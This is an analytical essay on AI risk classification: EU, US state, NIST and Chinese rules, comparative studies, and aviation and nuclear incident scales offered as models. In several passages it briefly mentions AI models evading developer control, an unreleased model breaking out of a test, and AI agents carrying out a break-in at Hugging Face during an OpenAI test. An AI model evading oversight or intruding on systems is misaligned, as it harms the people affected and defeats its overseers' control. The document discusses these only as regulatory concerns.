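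People designing an AI taxonomy make value choices when they decide whether to count lost benefits as harm, and whether to classify the Hugging Face break-in under the agents' behaviour or the company's decisions. Morgan and colleagues, who approach the subject as risk analysts, also say that categories require value choices. The disagreement is mostly about what to do next.

One reply is that stated rules at least let people see the values and object to them. The American experience supports this. The *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* recounts that congressional auditors criticised the department's 2014 review because it had not sufficiently documented how it identified threats and vulnerabilities, so outsiders could not easily validate the results or test the assumptions. The screening questions were partly a response to this criticism. Someone who thinks the department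 should plan for climate change can now point to the question that excludes it and argue that the question is wrong.

Choosing categories still requires judgement even when the rules are written down. RAND's team admits that another group could follow the same process and choose different hazards, and suggests having several committees work separately and compare their lists. Not everyone can use the right to object, either. Indian researchers put caste bias on a list because they knew to look for it, but a borrower rejected by a credit model because of caste may never learn the reason and is unlikely to read a taxonomy's rules. Bowker and Star advise recording the views that a classification overrode and paying attention to the people it leaves out, which requires someone to ask them.

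## Risk categories written into law and official guidance

When a risk category is written into a statute, its boundary determines who must spend money, open their files to inspectors or pay a fine. Mistakes are also harder to correct than in a research taxonomy, which can be revised in the next edition. A vague boundary is costly even if no harm occurs, because cautious companies pay for compliance the law may not require, while others decide that it doesn't apply to them. Omissions are harder to notice, and they leave nobody with a specific duty to prevent the omitted harm.

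The language model in the earlier example, which summarises claimants' letters for a benefits agency, may count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits. Suppliers must manage risks throughout such a system's life, keep technical documentation, provide for human oversight and pass an assessment before selling the system. But the Act exempts a system that does not materially influence the decision, for example because it only does preparatory work, unless it profiles people. The supplier could argue that a summary is preparatory. A claimants' charity could reply that the summary materially influences the decision if the caseworker reads nothing else. Most of the supplier's legal costs depend on whether the exemption applies.

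### The AI Act's tiers

The AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by use. Irigoyen and colleagues describe four tiers. The Act bans some uses, such as social scoring, and imposes strict duties on high-risk ones. Suppliers of chatbots and deepfake tools mostly have to tell people they are dealing with AI. Suppliers of spam filters and video games have few duties or none.

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. This definition omits the scenario, the first part of Kaplan and Garrick's triplet, but the lists of uses supply the scenarios. A supplier doesn't have to estimate a probability to find out which tier applies, because the legislators made that judgement when they wrote the lists.

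The high-risk list for stand-alone systems, Annex III, covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and justice and elections. As Mishcon de Reya's *Article 7 Amendments to Annex III* explains, the European Commission can add a use on its own only if the use falls within one of these areas and poses a risk at least equivalent to that of the uses already listed. An AI companion app for lonely adults appears to fit none of them, so the Commission probably could not add it without new legislation, however strong the evidence of harm.

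The European Parliament and the member states must change the law to add new bans. They did so on 8 July 2026, when they adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the act prohibits AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. An unofficial guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), states that the act raised the number of banned practices from eight to ten and that the new bans apply from 2 December.

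The same act postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for the uses in Annex III and by 12 months for AI in regulated products. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The benefits agency's supplier therefore has over a year left to argue about the boundary. The European Union also let the Commission limit some duties for products whose own safety rules give equivalent protection, so two high-risk systems may have different duties.

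The Act requires the European Commission to assess every year whether Annex III and the list of bans need amending. This gives both lists the regular review that provisional categories need, but the Commission can amend them on its own only for uses within Annex III's eight areas.

### Systemic risk in EU law

A list of uses works poorly for a general-purpose model, which can draft contracts in the morning and write software in the afternoon. The AI Act therefore has a separate set of rules for these models, and its strictest duties apply to models "with systemic risk". Under the Act's definition, a risk is systemic if it meets three conditions:

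- it is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models;
- it has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole;
- it can spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the companies that build on a model and their customers.

High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. Because that comparison is open to dispute, the Act adds a measurable threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that developers must notify the EU within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they have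 reached it. They may still argue that their model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) adds that the argument must concern what the model can do.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. The criteria in the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) include the number of users and the model's access to tools. The Commission must change the threshold when technical progress requires it.

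Because the definition compares a model with the best ones available, a model can stop qualifying without becoming any safer. Suppose a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. Three years later, much better models exist, and the Commission raises the threshold to 10²⁶ in response. The old model can still guide the novice, but it no longer matches the most advanced models and the presumption no longer covers it. For it to qualify again, the Commission would have to designate it, after showing that its capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the leading models.

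The words "specific to" also limit which risks count. Voice-cloning fraud could cost Europeans a great deal of money, but it is not specific to the most capable models if criminals can commit it with small, cheap ones.

One advantage of a broad definition is that it can cover products nobody had in mind when writing it. The AI Act has no category for AI agents, but the European Commission considers the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models sufficient to cover them, so legislators did not have to amend it when agents became common.

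### The other meaning of systemic risk

The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term for harms from AI's wide use, however advanced the model is. The two meanings overlap only occasionally:

| Case | *International AI Safety Report* | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| A terrorist uses a leading model to design a pathogen | Malicious use | Systemic risk |
| A leading model evades its developer's control | Malfunction | Systemic risk |
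| Law firms stop hiring junior staff because AI drafts contracts well | Systemic risk | Systemic only if the effect is specific to the most capable models and meets the other conditions |
| People who use a simple companion app become lonelier | Systemic risk | Not systemic if a less capable model would have the same effect |

A minister who asks for "spending on systemic risk" could therefore receive two very different budgets, one for biosecurity and cyber defence and one for retraining workers.

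The EU's Digital Services Act also uses the term "systemic risk". It requires very large platforms and search engines to assess four categories: illegal content, effects on fundamental rights, effects on public debate and elections, and harm to minors and well-being. A company that runs a social network and trains a leading model has to follow both this definition and the AI Act's. Academic usage is wider still. Irigoyen and colleagues list 13 categories that Uuk and colleagues proposed for systemic risks from general-purpose AI, including warfare, environmental damage and harm to non-humans. An official can avoid most of the confusion by writing "systemic risk under the AI Act".

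### The EU Code of Practice

The Act's definition does not name any particular systemic risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, names four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyber offence, meaning help with attacks on computer systems;
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

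The Code is voluntary, but signing and following it is the simplest way for a company to show it complies with the Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter must assess all four risks for every model with systemic risk.

Companies must also look for systemic risks beyond the four named ones. A company begins with five broad types of harm: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It lists the risks of each type that its model could pose, drawing on what it knows about this model and similar ones. Next it examines where each risk comes from and its nature, such as how fast the harm would spread and whether anyone could reverse it. Finally it decides which of these risks are systemic and treats them the same way as the four named risks, which includes writing scenarios and testing the model.

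Suppose a company notices users becoming emotionally dependent on its model. It could list this under public health, find that the harm builds slowly but affects millions of people, and treat it as a systemic risk. A competitor with similar evidence might decide that a weaker model would have the same effect, and leave the harm off its list. Both companies would have followed the process. The Commission could question either decision, but no provision in the Code determines which is correct.

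Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter also undertake to assess risks during development, a period the Act may not cover. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A developer whose unreleased model broke out of a test might therefore argue that the Act did not yet apply.

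### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It concerns "catastrophic risk", which it defines by the amount of damage and the way the damage comes about. The risk must be foreseeable and material. A frontier model must contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It must also do so in one of these ways:

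- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

California law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is therefore presumed to pose systemic risk under EU law but isn't a frontier model under California's. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

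These limits are clear enough for a company's lawyer to apply quickly, but they leave a lot out. If criminals used a model for 100 separate frauds of $20 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single incident would reach $1 billion. If a model's faulty medical advice killed 60 patients, the death toll would be high enough, but the cause would not match any of the three causes covered.

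The law also covers development and storage, so it applies to unreleased models, which the AI Act may not. The Hugging Face break-in was the sort of cyberattack the law describes, though the damage was apparently far below the law's threshold. However, the definition concerns risk rather than damage already done, and after July 2026 a developer would struggle to claim that a larger attack of the same kind was unforeseeable.

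New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version covered "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law, including the same revenue threshold. It takes effect in January 2027. Companies that operate in both states benefit from the similarity, but anything missing from California's definition is now likely to be missing from New York's too.

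### Guidance from NIST and China

Official guidance can afford longer lists, because nobody pays a fine for falling under a heading. In July 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a profile of generative AI, AI 600-1, with twelve risks that such systems create or make worse:

- information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- confabulation, meaning confident falsehoods;
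- dangerous, violent or hateful content;
- data privacy;
- environmental impacts;
- harmful bias and homogenisation;
- human-AI configuration, which includes relying too much on a system;
- information integrity;
- information security;
- intellectual property;
- obscene, degrading or abusive content;
- value chain and component integration, meaning faults in parts from other suppliers.

The list mixes kinds of content with consequences and sources of risk, so its categories don't share a single basis of division. It works well enough as a checklist, but it has no heading for loss of control, which both the EU Code and California's law have since included.

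NIST can revise the profile without a vote in Congress, which makes it quick to update but also easy to change for political reasons. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the broader framework that includes the profile. Three of the profile's twelve headings (information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts) cover closely related subjects.

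China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the country's cybersecurity standards committee released in September 2025, is also guidance. It sorts risks by where they arise into three groups: those inherent in the technology, such as flaws in models and data; those that come from using it, such as cyberattacks; and wider effects on society, the environment and ethics, a group added in version 2.0. The risks it covers include the spread of knowledge about weapons and the loss of human control. It suggests five grades of risk, based on where a system is used, how capable it is and how widely people use it. China's binding rules are mainly in its measures on generative AI services.

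### The official texts compared

| Text | Basis of division | Threshold | Closed or open list | Who may amend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, banned practices | Use | None by size; each ban has its own conditions | Closed, ten practices | Parliament and member states |
| AI Act, Annex III | Use | A listed use, with exemptions for minor tasks | Closed areas; the uses within them can grow | Commission for uses; Parliament and member states for areas |
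| AI Act, systemic risk | A model's capability and the scale of harm | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Open definition | Commission for the threshold; Parliament and member states for the definition |
| EU Code of Practice | Kind of harm | As for systemic risk | Four named risks and a search for others | AI Office (part of the Commission) organises reviews; each company adds risks for its own models |
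| California's SB 53 | Amount of damage and how it happens | 10²⁶ operations; more than 50 casualties or $1 billion | Closed | State legislature, with yearly advice from a state department on who is covered |
| New York's RAISE Act | Close to California's | Close to California's | Closed | State legislature |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Mixed | None | Twelve risks; users may add others | NIST |
| China's Framework 2.0 | Where the risk arises | None; five suggested grades | Open to revision | The standards committee |

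The texts that carry penalties mostly have closed lists or numerical thresholds, while the voluntary ones have longer, looser lists. The EU Code, California's law, NIST's profile and the Chinese framework all name biological and other mass-casualty weapons. The EU Code and the American statutes do not name job losses or concentrated economic power as risks.

### AIR 2024

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, by researchers at Stanford, Virginia Tech and other institutions, was the first large comparison of official and company risk categories. The researchers read every line of eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI developers. They recorded each risk that a policy explicitly mentioned and grouped similar risks from the bottom up. They used no language models, to avoid invented entries. The resulting taxonomy has four levels,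 with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories.

The total of 314 categories partly reflects how finely the researchers chose to split two subjects, discrimination and privacy. They combined each discriminatory activity with each of 20 protected characteristics, such as caste or pregnancy, which produced 60 categories. They treated privacy the same way and got 72, so the two subjects account for 132 of the 314.

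All the company policies prohibited harassment, privacy violations and illegal activity in some form. But only one, from the image-generation company Stability AI, specifically covered sexual images made without consent. None covered harm to workers, such as excessive surveillance or worse jobs, although President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did.

The governments' policies all covered risks such as automated decisions, unsafe autonomous operation, discrimination and privacy. (The paper gives the number of shared categories as seven but lists ten.) Only China's rules covered "disrupting social order". The EU's texts, including recitals (the non-binding passages that explain a law's purpose), mentioned 23 of the 45 third-level categories. The AI Act attached mandatory requirements to only seven of its categories. A government that counts the risks a law mentions could therefore greatly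 overestimate how much the law requires.

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* concludes that companies' policies cover more risks than governments' rules, so governments may be able to add requirements without burdening some companies. This seems too optimistic, because most of the company policies tell customers what they may not do with a model, and banning customers from harassing people burdens a developer much less than a duty to prevent the harassment. The policies of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Baidu covered over 90% of the categories in China's generative AI measures. For two categories they did not explicitly mention, unsafe autonomous operation and advice in regulated fields such as medicine, the companies' disclaimers made users bear the risk.

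The researchers also left out the policies companies use to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, so their comparison provides little information about loss of control or the other extreme risks that California later wrote into law.

Several of the findings are out of date. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order, the only policy in the sample that covered harm to workers. The EU has banned AI systems that generate intimate images without consent, a risk that almost no company policy listed two years earlier. The EU Code, both American state laws and China's framework all came after the comparison. Such a comparison probably needs repeating every year or two, which is hard to do by hand.

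### The MIT and CSET map

The MIT AI Risk Initiative and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) use a language model to rate how well AI governance documents cover each of the 24 subdomains in MIT's risk taxonomy. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reported in April 2026 that they had classified over 1,000 documents from AGORA, CSET's archive of AI laws, standards and similar texts. It also describes an earlier pilot that compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents.

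Because of these results, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* replaced a five-point scale with a more reliable three-point one (no coverage, minimal coverage and good coverage), according to a summary by the Substack newsletter learnbydoingwithsteven. It also revised its instructions to make the model less overconfident.

MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Subdomain* lists the subdomains that the most and the fewest documents cover:

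| Most covered | Least covered |
|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems and attacks on them | AI welfare and rights |
| Governance failure | Multi-agent risks |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
| Loss of privacy | Concentration of power |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

Established law or engineering exists for most of the subjects on the left, and the team suggests this is one reason for the pattern. Multi-agent risks rank near the bottom, although the Hugging Face break-in involved several agents working for the same company.

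"Governance failure" probably does not belong in the left-hand column. An older page of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's map warns that the language model misapplied this subdomain, so the team could not use the result. The current page keeps the result and warns more generally that the model overestimates coverage wherever a text uses governance language, as nearly every law does. The team published the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, which uses the archive as it stood on 23 March 2026, while a validation study was still under way.

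The archive also consists mostly of American documents in English, many of them federal proposals, so the ranking reflects the US federal government's interests more than the world's. Many of the documents have no legal force. According to the newsletter, most count as "hard law", but only 44% of those are in force, while 43% are defunct and 12% are still proposals. The map is useful for finding documents about a neglected risk, but much less useful for judging whether a well-covered risk is under control.

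*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) looks at that question more directly, on a smaller scale. It scores 21 laws, frameworks and company policies against 29 risks. A risk scores 0 if the text doesn't mention it, 1 if the text refers to it, 2 if there are some provisions to reduce it and 3 if there is also enforcement. The average was 0.64. Of the 609 combinations of text and risk, 58% scored 0 and about 2% scored 3. One person chose the texts and scored them, so another coder might well get different figures. But the large gap between mentioning a risk and enforcing a rule is consistent with AIR 2024's count of 23 categories against seven.

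### A closed list or an open process

The main argument for a short closed list is that a regulator can enforce it. California's attorney general can establish how much computing power a developer used and how much revenue it had. An official with a small staff also knows what to check. Under an open process, the regulator has to show that a company should have recognised a risk nobody had named, and will often lose that argument to a company with more engineers and better data.

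A closed list can only protect people from harms its writers foresaw. The EU's AI Act did not specifically ban tools for making intimate images of people until legislators amended it. A precise list can also serve bad aims. AIR 2024 notes that China's detailed categories include "undermining national unity", and regards the effort to make companies avoid some of these risks as censorship.

Companies have weak incentives to search widely under an open process. Franklin observes that companies' own frameworks are strongest on technical safety, which also helps them sell products, and mostly ignore market concentration and lost jobs. A team that has just spent months testing a model for the EU Code's four named risks may also underestimate the risks that the Code does not name, just as people who saw the shortened fault tree in Fischhoff and colleagues' experiment underestimated what it left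 out.

Canada assigns risk levels by questionnaire rather than by a list of uses. Its federal departments must answer 51 questions about risk and 34 about safeguards before they automate a decision about people, as Irigoyen and colleagues explain. The score places the project in one of four levels, and the highest requires outside review and human override. New kinds of systems can be classified this way without amending the law. But whoever writes and weights the questions decides which harms count, and the rule covers only the government's own projects, where officials have less reason to distort their answers.

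The EU Code's combination of named risks and a required search for others seems the better model, provided the two parts carry different duties. A regulator can fairly penalise a company for failing to reduce a named risk. For unnamed risks, it can penalise a company for not searching or not recording its search, which is much easier to prove than a wrong conclusion. Companies should also have to report which risks they considered and rejected. If three developers reject the same risk for different reasons, the regulator has grounds to examine it and perhaps name it.

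Adding a new risk category to the law would still take time. The European Commission can add high-risk uses only within areas that legislators chose in 2024, and California's legislature has to pass a new law to add a fourth route to catastrophe. A government could instead let its regulator add a category immediately. Companies would have to assess and report the risk but would not face fines, and the category would lapse after two years unless the legislature confirmed it. Companies would object to the uncertainty, with some justification, but a written category would show them what is covered more clearly than an open definition does.

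## Classifying accidents and incidents after they happen

Investigators classify events that have already happened, while legislators choose categories for harms they expect. Classifying past accidents is still difficult because most have several causes and some of the facts take years to come out. Aviation and nuclear power have both had international classifications for decades. Aviation's categories record what kind of accident happened so that analysts can look for patterns, while the nuclear scale is used to tell the public how serious an event was. The people who collect AI incidents are trying both to find patterns and to inform the public about severity.

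### Aviation's occurrence categories

Airlines and regulators can learn from each other's accidents more easily if they describe them in the same terms. In 1999 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), an American group of officials and industry leaders, set up a joint team to agree on those terms. They also did so because older taxonomies often had no place for hazards from new technology, according to *CAST/ICAO Common Taxonomy Team (CICTT)*. The team's experts come from airlines, manufacturers, pilots' associations, regulators and accident investigators.

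ICAO's *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017) contains 36 categories. Each has a name, a short code, a definition and usage notes. The notes settle many borderline cases. For example, a collision with a bird goes under "bird", but a collision with a deer on the runway goes under "wildlife".

The most important design rule is that one accident can have several codes. If an engine fails and the crew then lose control, the coder enters both, because the team's aim is prevention and every relevant element deserves attention. The categories can therefore overlap, and they don't have to be the same kind of thing. "Icing" is a condition, "loss of control" is an event and "security related" covers deliberate acts such as sabotage. Such a list is unsuitable for ranking risks, but analysts can use it to find patterns if they count accidents and codes separately.

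Air France Flight 447 shows how the coding works. On 1 June 2009, on the way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, ice crystals blocked the probes that measured the aircraft's airspeed. The autopilot switched itself off, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, which means that its wings no longer produced enough lift. The crew never recovered, and all 228 people on board died when it hit the Atlantic. A coder who followed ICAO's notes would probably reach these answers:

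| Category | Does it apply? |
|---|---|
| Loss of control in flight | Yes. The notes count a stall as a loss of control |
| Icing | Yes. The notes include ice on sensors, and tell coders to enter both categories when icing and loss of control occur together |
| Failure of a system other than the engines | Arguable. The probes gave false readings, but only because of the ice |
| Controlled flight into terrain | No. This is for crews who hit the ground or water while still in control |
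| Unknown or undetermined | Perhaps at first. Search teams did not recover the flight recorders until 2011 |

The distinction between losing control and flying into terrain matters because the remedies differ. Training to recognise a stall might have helped this crew, but an alarm that warns of approaching ground would not have. ICAO also separates "unknown", where the coder lacks information, from "other", where no category fits. Investigators need better evidence if "unknown" grows, while growth in "other" means the taxonomy needs a new category.

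One of the rules affects how blame is assigned. If a technical failure makes an aircraft uncontrollable, the coder enters only the failure. If the crew could still have controlled it but did not, the coder adds "loss of control". In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, software that relied on a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. After the first crash, Boeing pointed to an existing procedure that crews could use to stop this. Whether a coder adds "loss of control" depends on whether they accept that argument or think an ordinary crew had no realistic chance.

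An international group reviews how countries have coded accidents to aircraft of more than 5,700 kg. According to ICAO, it includes about 17 states and regional bodies and about eight representatives of manufacturers, among them Boeing and Airbus. The manufacturers know their aircraft best, but they have an interest in how accidents are coded. A similar group for AI would face the same difficulty, since developers hold most of the records of what their systems did.

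The joint team publishes numbered editions with a list of every revision. Bird strikes counted as "other" until October 2008, when they got their own category, and the team suggests in its notes that users recode their older records. A passenger's heart attack counted as a cabin safety event until October 2013 and now counts as a medical event, so anyone who compared 2012 with 2014 without reading the notes might conclude that cabins had become safer.

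Between 2011 and 2017 the team added notes that fitted drones into the existing categories instead of creating a new one. A drone running out of battery, for example, now counts as a "fuel related" event. AI taxonomies could treat agents the same way, because a separate category would hide what agents' failures have in common with those of other AI systems.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) prefers a simpler scheme. Its *Occurrence category taxonomy and terminology* explains that simple coding greatly improves data quality. The ATSB therefore includes only categories that are reported often or are uncommon but important. Loss of control of an AI system would qualify as uncommon but important.

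### HFACS

The occurrence categories show that the crew of Flight 447 lost control, but not why. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which psychologists Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed for the US military around 2000, sorts human causes into 19 categories across four levels.

| Level | What it covers | Flight 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Errors and rule-breaking by the people at the controls | A pilot pulled the nose up, and the crew did not recognise the stall |
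| Preconditions for unsafe acts | The crew's state of mind, teamwork and surroundings | It was dark, the stall warning started and stopped, and the pilots coordinated badly |
| Unsafe supervision | Training, planning and oversight by managers | The pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude |
| Organisational influences | Resources, culture and procedures | The airline had begun to replace this type of probe but had not reached this aircraft |

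The upper levels discourage investigators from stopping at "pilot error", but don't guarantee that they will find causes at those levels. Analysts of accidents in Oman's air force coded 46.7% of the contributing factors as unsafe acts and only 9.8% as organisational influences. The air force may have had few organisational faults, but it is also easier to hear a pilot's mistake on a cockpit recording than to trace a budget decision made years earlier.

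Most tests have found good agreement between coders. In *Proactive Safety Management in Trauma Care*, Cohen, Cabrera and colleagues (2018) had three trained analysts classify 1,137 work interruptions in a hospital trauma centre. Their kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was 0.68. In *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system*, O'Connor, Walliser and Philips asked 22 military officers to code an aviation incident that could easily have caused serious injury, and the mean kappa was 0.75.

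That figure can mislead, because the officers agreed most about factors that had played no part. In another exercise, raters of two accident scenarios agreed reasonably well about most of the codes that did not apply, but not about the codes that at least half of them thought were causes. Raters who agree on which factors were absent can still disagree about which were present, as did the two clerks who agreed on 92% of incidents but on only one case of loss of control.

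*Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* reports a less favourable test in a small military air traffic control organisation, where neither the controllers nor the human factors specialists agreed well on the categories. By contrast, Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, in *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers and found that most reported acceptable agreement. However, Wiegmann and Shappell created the system, and coders in such studies usually sort causes that an investigator has already written down, which is easier than finding them.

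Training also affects how reliably people classify causes. Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, recruited 125 safety professionals from two-day workshops and gave them 95 real causes to classify, five for each category. They judged the system reliable, but found that reliability depended on training, the number of causes people had to code and how closely they kept to the framework. A government that gave clerks a list of AI incident categories without any training should expect worse results.

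HFACS has no category for software that chooses its own actions, but its levels could be useful for AI. In an analyst's record of the Hugging Face intrusion, the unsafe act could be the agents' intrusion, the precondition could be any weakness in the test environment, and the supervision entry could be OpenAI's decision to run the test. Stuart Russell and Heidy Khlaaf could both accept that record, though they would disagree about which entry mattered most.

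### The nuclear event scale

In 1990, experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) describes it as a communication tool for the public, the media and technical specialists. The scale is designed so that severity rises about tenfold with each level.

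| Level | Public name | Example or coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below scale | No safety significance |
| 1 | Anomaly | Weakened safeguards only |
| 2 | Incident | More seriously weakened safeguards, or minor actual consequences |
| 3 | Serious incident | A leak of 300 tonnes of highly radioactive water at Fukushima in 2013 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | One death from radiation |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
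| 6 | Serious accident | An explosion of nuclear waste at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986; Fukushima, 2011 |

A regulator checks each event against three criteria and uses the highest result. One criterion is the effect on people and the environment. At the lower levels this depends on how much radiation people received, but from Level 4 upwards it can depend on how much radioactive material escaped. The IAEA chose to use the amount released because a quick evacuation can keep doses low even after a very bad accident. To compare different materials, regulators convert them into an equivalent amount of iodine-131, measured in terabecquerels (trillions of radioactive decays per second).

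Another criterion is damage to barriers inside a large plant, such as when a core melts but the building around it holds. The last criterion, "defence in depth", is how many safeguards failed and how many were left. Under this criterion, an event that harmed nobody can be rated no higher than Level 3, and can reach Level 3 only at a site where the failure of every safeguard could cause an accident of Level 5 or above. Within that limit, a regulator can add one level if several safeguards failed for the same reason, or if the procedures or safety culture were poor.

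The defence-in-depth criterion is the most useful part of INES for AI because it is used to rate near misses. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse could have rated as high as Level 3.

The IAEA also advises against using the ratings to compare the safety of countries or plants, because serious events are too few and countries report minor ones differently. The scale does not cover military uses or malicious acts.

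### Fukushima and the IAEA's reply

INES did poorly in its largest test. A week after the tsunami of March 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator gave three damaged reactors at Fukushima separate Level 5 ratings. On 12 April it rerated them as a single Level 7 event. Brumfiel's *Nuclear Agency Faces Reform Calls* describes the confusion in the press and the public anxiety that followed, and calls it bizarre that national regulators set the ratings instead of the IAEA.

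Fukushima's rating rose because officials now had figures for the release, not because they lumped the three reactors together. Japanese officials estimated the total release at 370,000 or 630,000 terabecquerels, and Level 7 begins at several tens of thousands. At least one reactor must have released a third of the total or more, which even on the lower estimate is over 120,000 terabecquerels, enough for Level 7 on its own. The American Nuclear Society's *Was Fukushima Rated Correctly on INES?* argues that events had justified a higher rating a week or two earlier, so the delay made people think the accident was getting worse.

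The new rating also put Fukushima level with Chernobyl, which had released about ten times as much radioactivity. Understanding Uncertainty's *A disastrous piece of risk communication?*, from a Cambridge University programme on risk, points out that the technical definition of Level 7 concerns the amount released, while the public wording refers to "widespread health and environmental effects". The Japanese announcement gave the technical definition and did not mention health. The article jokingly proposes extending the scale to 11, to make the serious point that Level 7 covers both a release of 50,000 terabecquerels and Chernobyl's 5.2 million, which is about a hundred times larger.

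The IAEA largely accepted the criticism. Dalton (2012), in *INES 'Did Not Play Its Part' In Fukushima-Daiichi Communications*, reports that Denis Flory, the agency's deputy director-general, promised new guidance for severe accidents. The agency published this in *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014), which includes an annex on accidents that are still developing. The agency also stresses there that countries rate events retrospectively and should not use a rating to decide on an emergency response. That is sensible, but people want to know how serious an accident is while it is happening. The older manual recommended a provisional rating followed by a final one, with an explanation of any difference. Japan called its ratings provisional, but people were still alarmed when they changed.

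National control of the ratings also remained a problem. When Japan rated the 2013 water leak at Level 3, the IAEA asked why it had rated this leak but no other event at the site since the meltdowns.

### Definitions and databases for AI

In 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

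Older industries define these terms differently. *ICAO severity classifications for occurrences*, from the Dutch air traffic control organisation LVNL, notes that an accident and a "serious incident" differ only in the result. A near miss is therefore an incident in aviation, and usually in the nuclear industry, but a hazard in the OECD's terms. In aviation, a hazard is a lasting condition, and ICAO (2014) gives the example of an unknown medical condition. An official who combines figures from different bodies should first check whether each body counts cases where nobody was harmed as "incidents".

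In 2025 the OECD followed its definitions with a common reporting framework. Its 29 criteria cover what happened, who was harmed and how badly, and what kind of AI system was involved. Countries can adapt the framework to their own laws. ICAO's team made a similar compromise: it offered its categories as a target for new databases and didn't expect anyone to change existing ones at once. This approach is slow, but countries are more likely to accept it than a single compulsory form.

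The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases that began in 2020. It stores reports, many of them news articles, that members of the public and experts submit. Its *List of taxonomies* names three classifications that outside organisations have contributed and remain responsible for. CSET's covers harms, another covers technical causes, and the third is the MIT scheme of entity, intent, timing and domain. Each incident has one entry, which can carry several labels.

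### The MIT incident tracker

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to add severity ratings to the database's reports. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy* lists 13 kinds of harm, each with five severity levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Ten of these kinds, including physical harm, property damage and financial loss, build on CSET's taxonomy. MIT's team added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe) and child sexual exploitation.

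INES compares releases of different radioactive substances by converting them to equivalent amounts of iodine-131. AI harms such as a stolen pension and a ruined reputation have no common unit, so a single score would have to set how much weight each gets. Rating each kind of harm separately avoids this, but it gives a minister 13 ratings of an incident's severity instead of one. The totals for different kinds of harm also overlap, because one incident can cause several.

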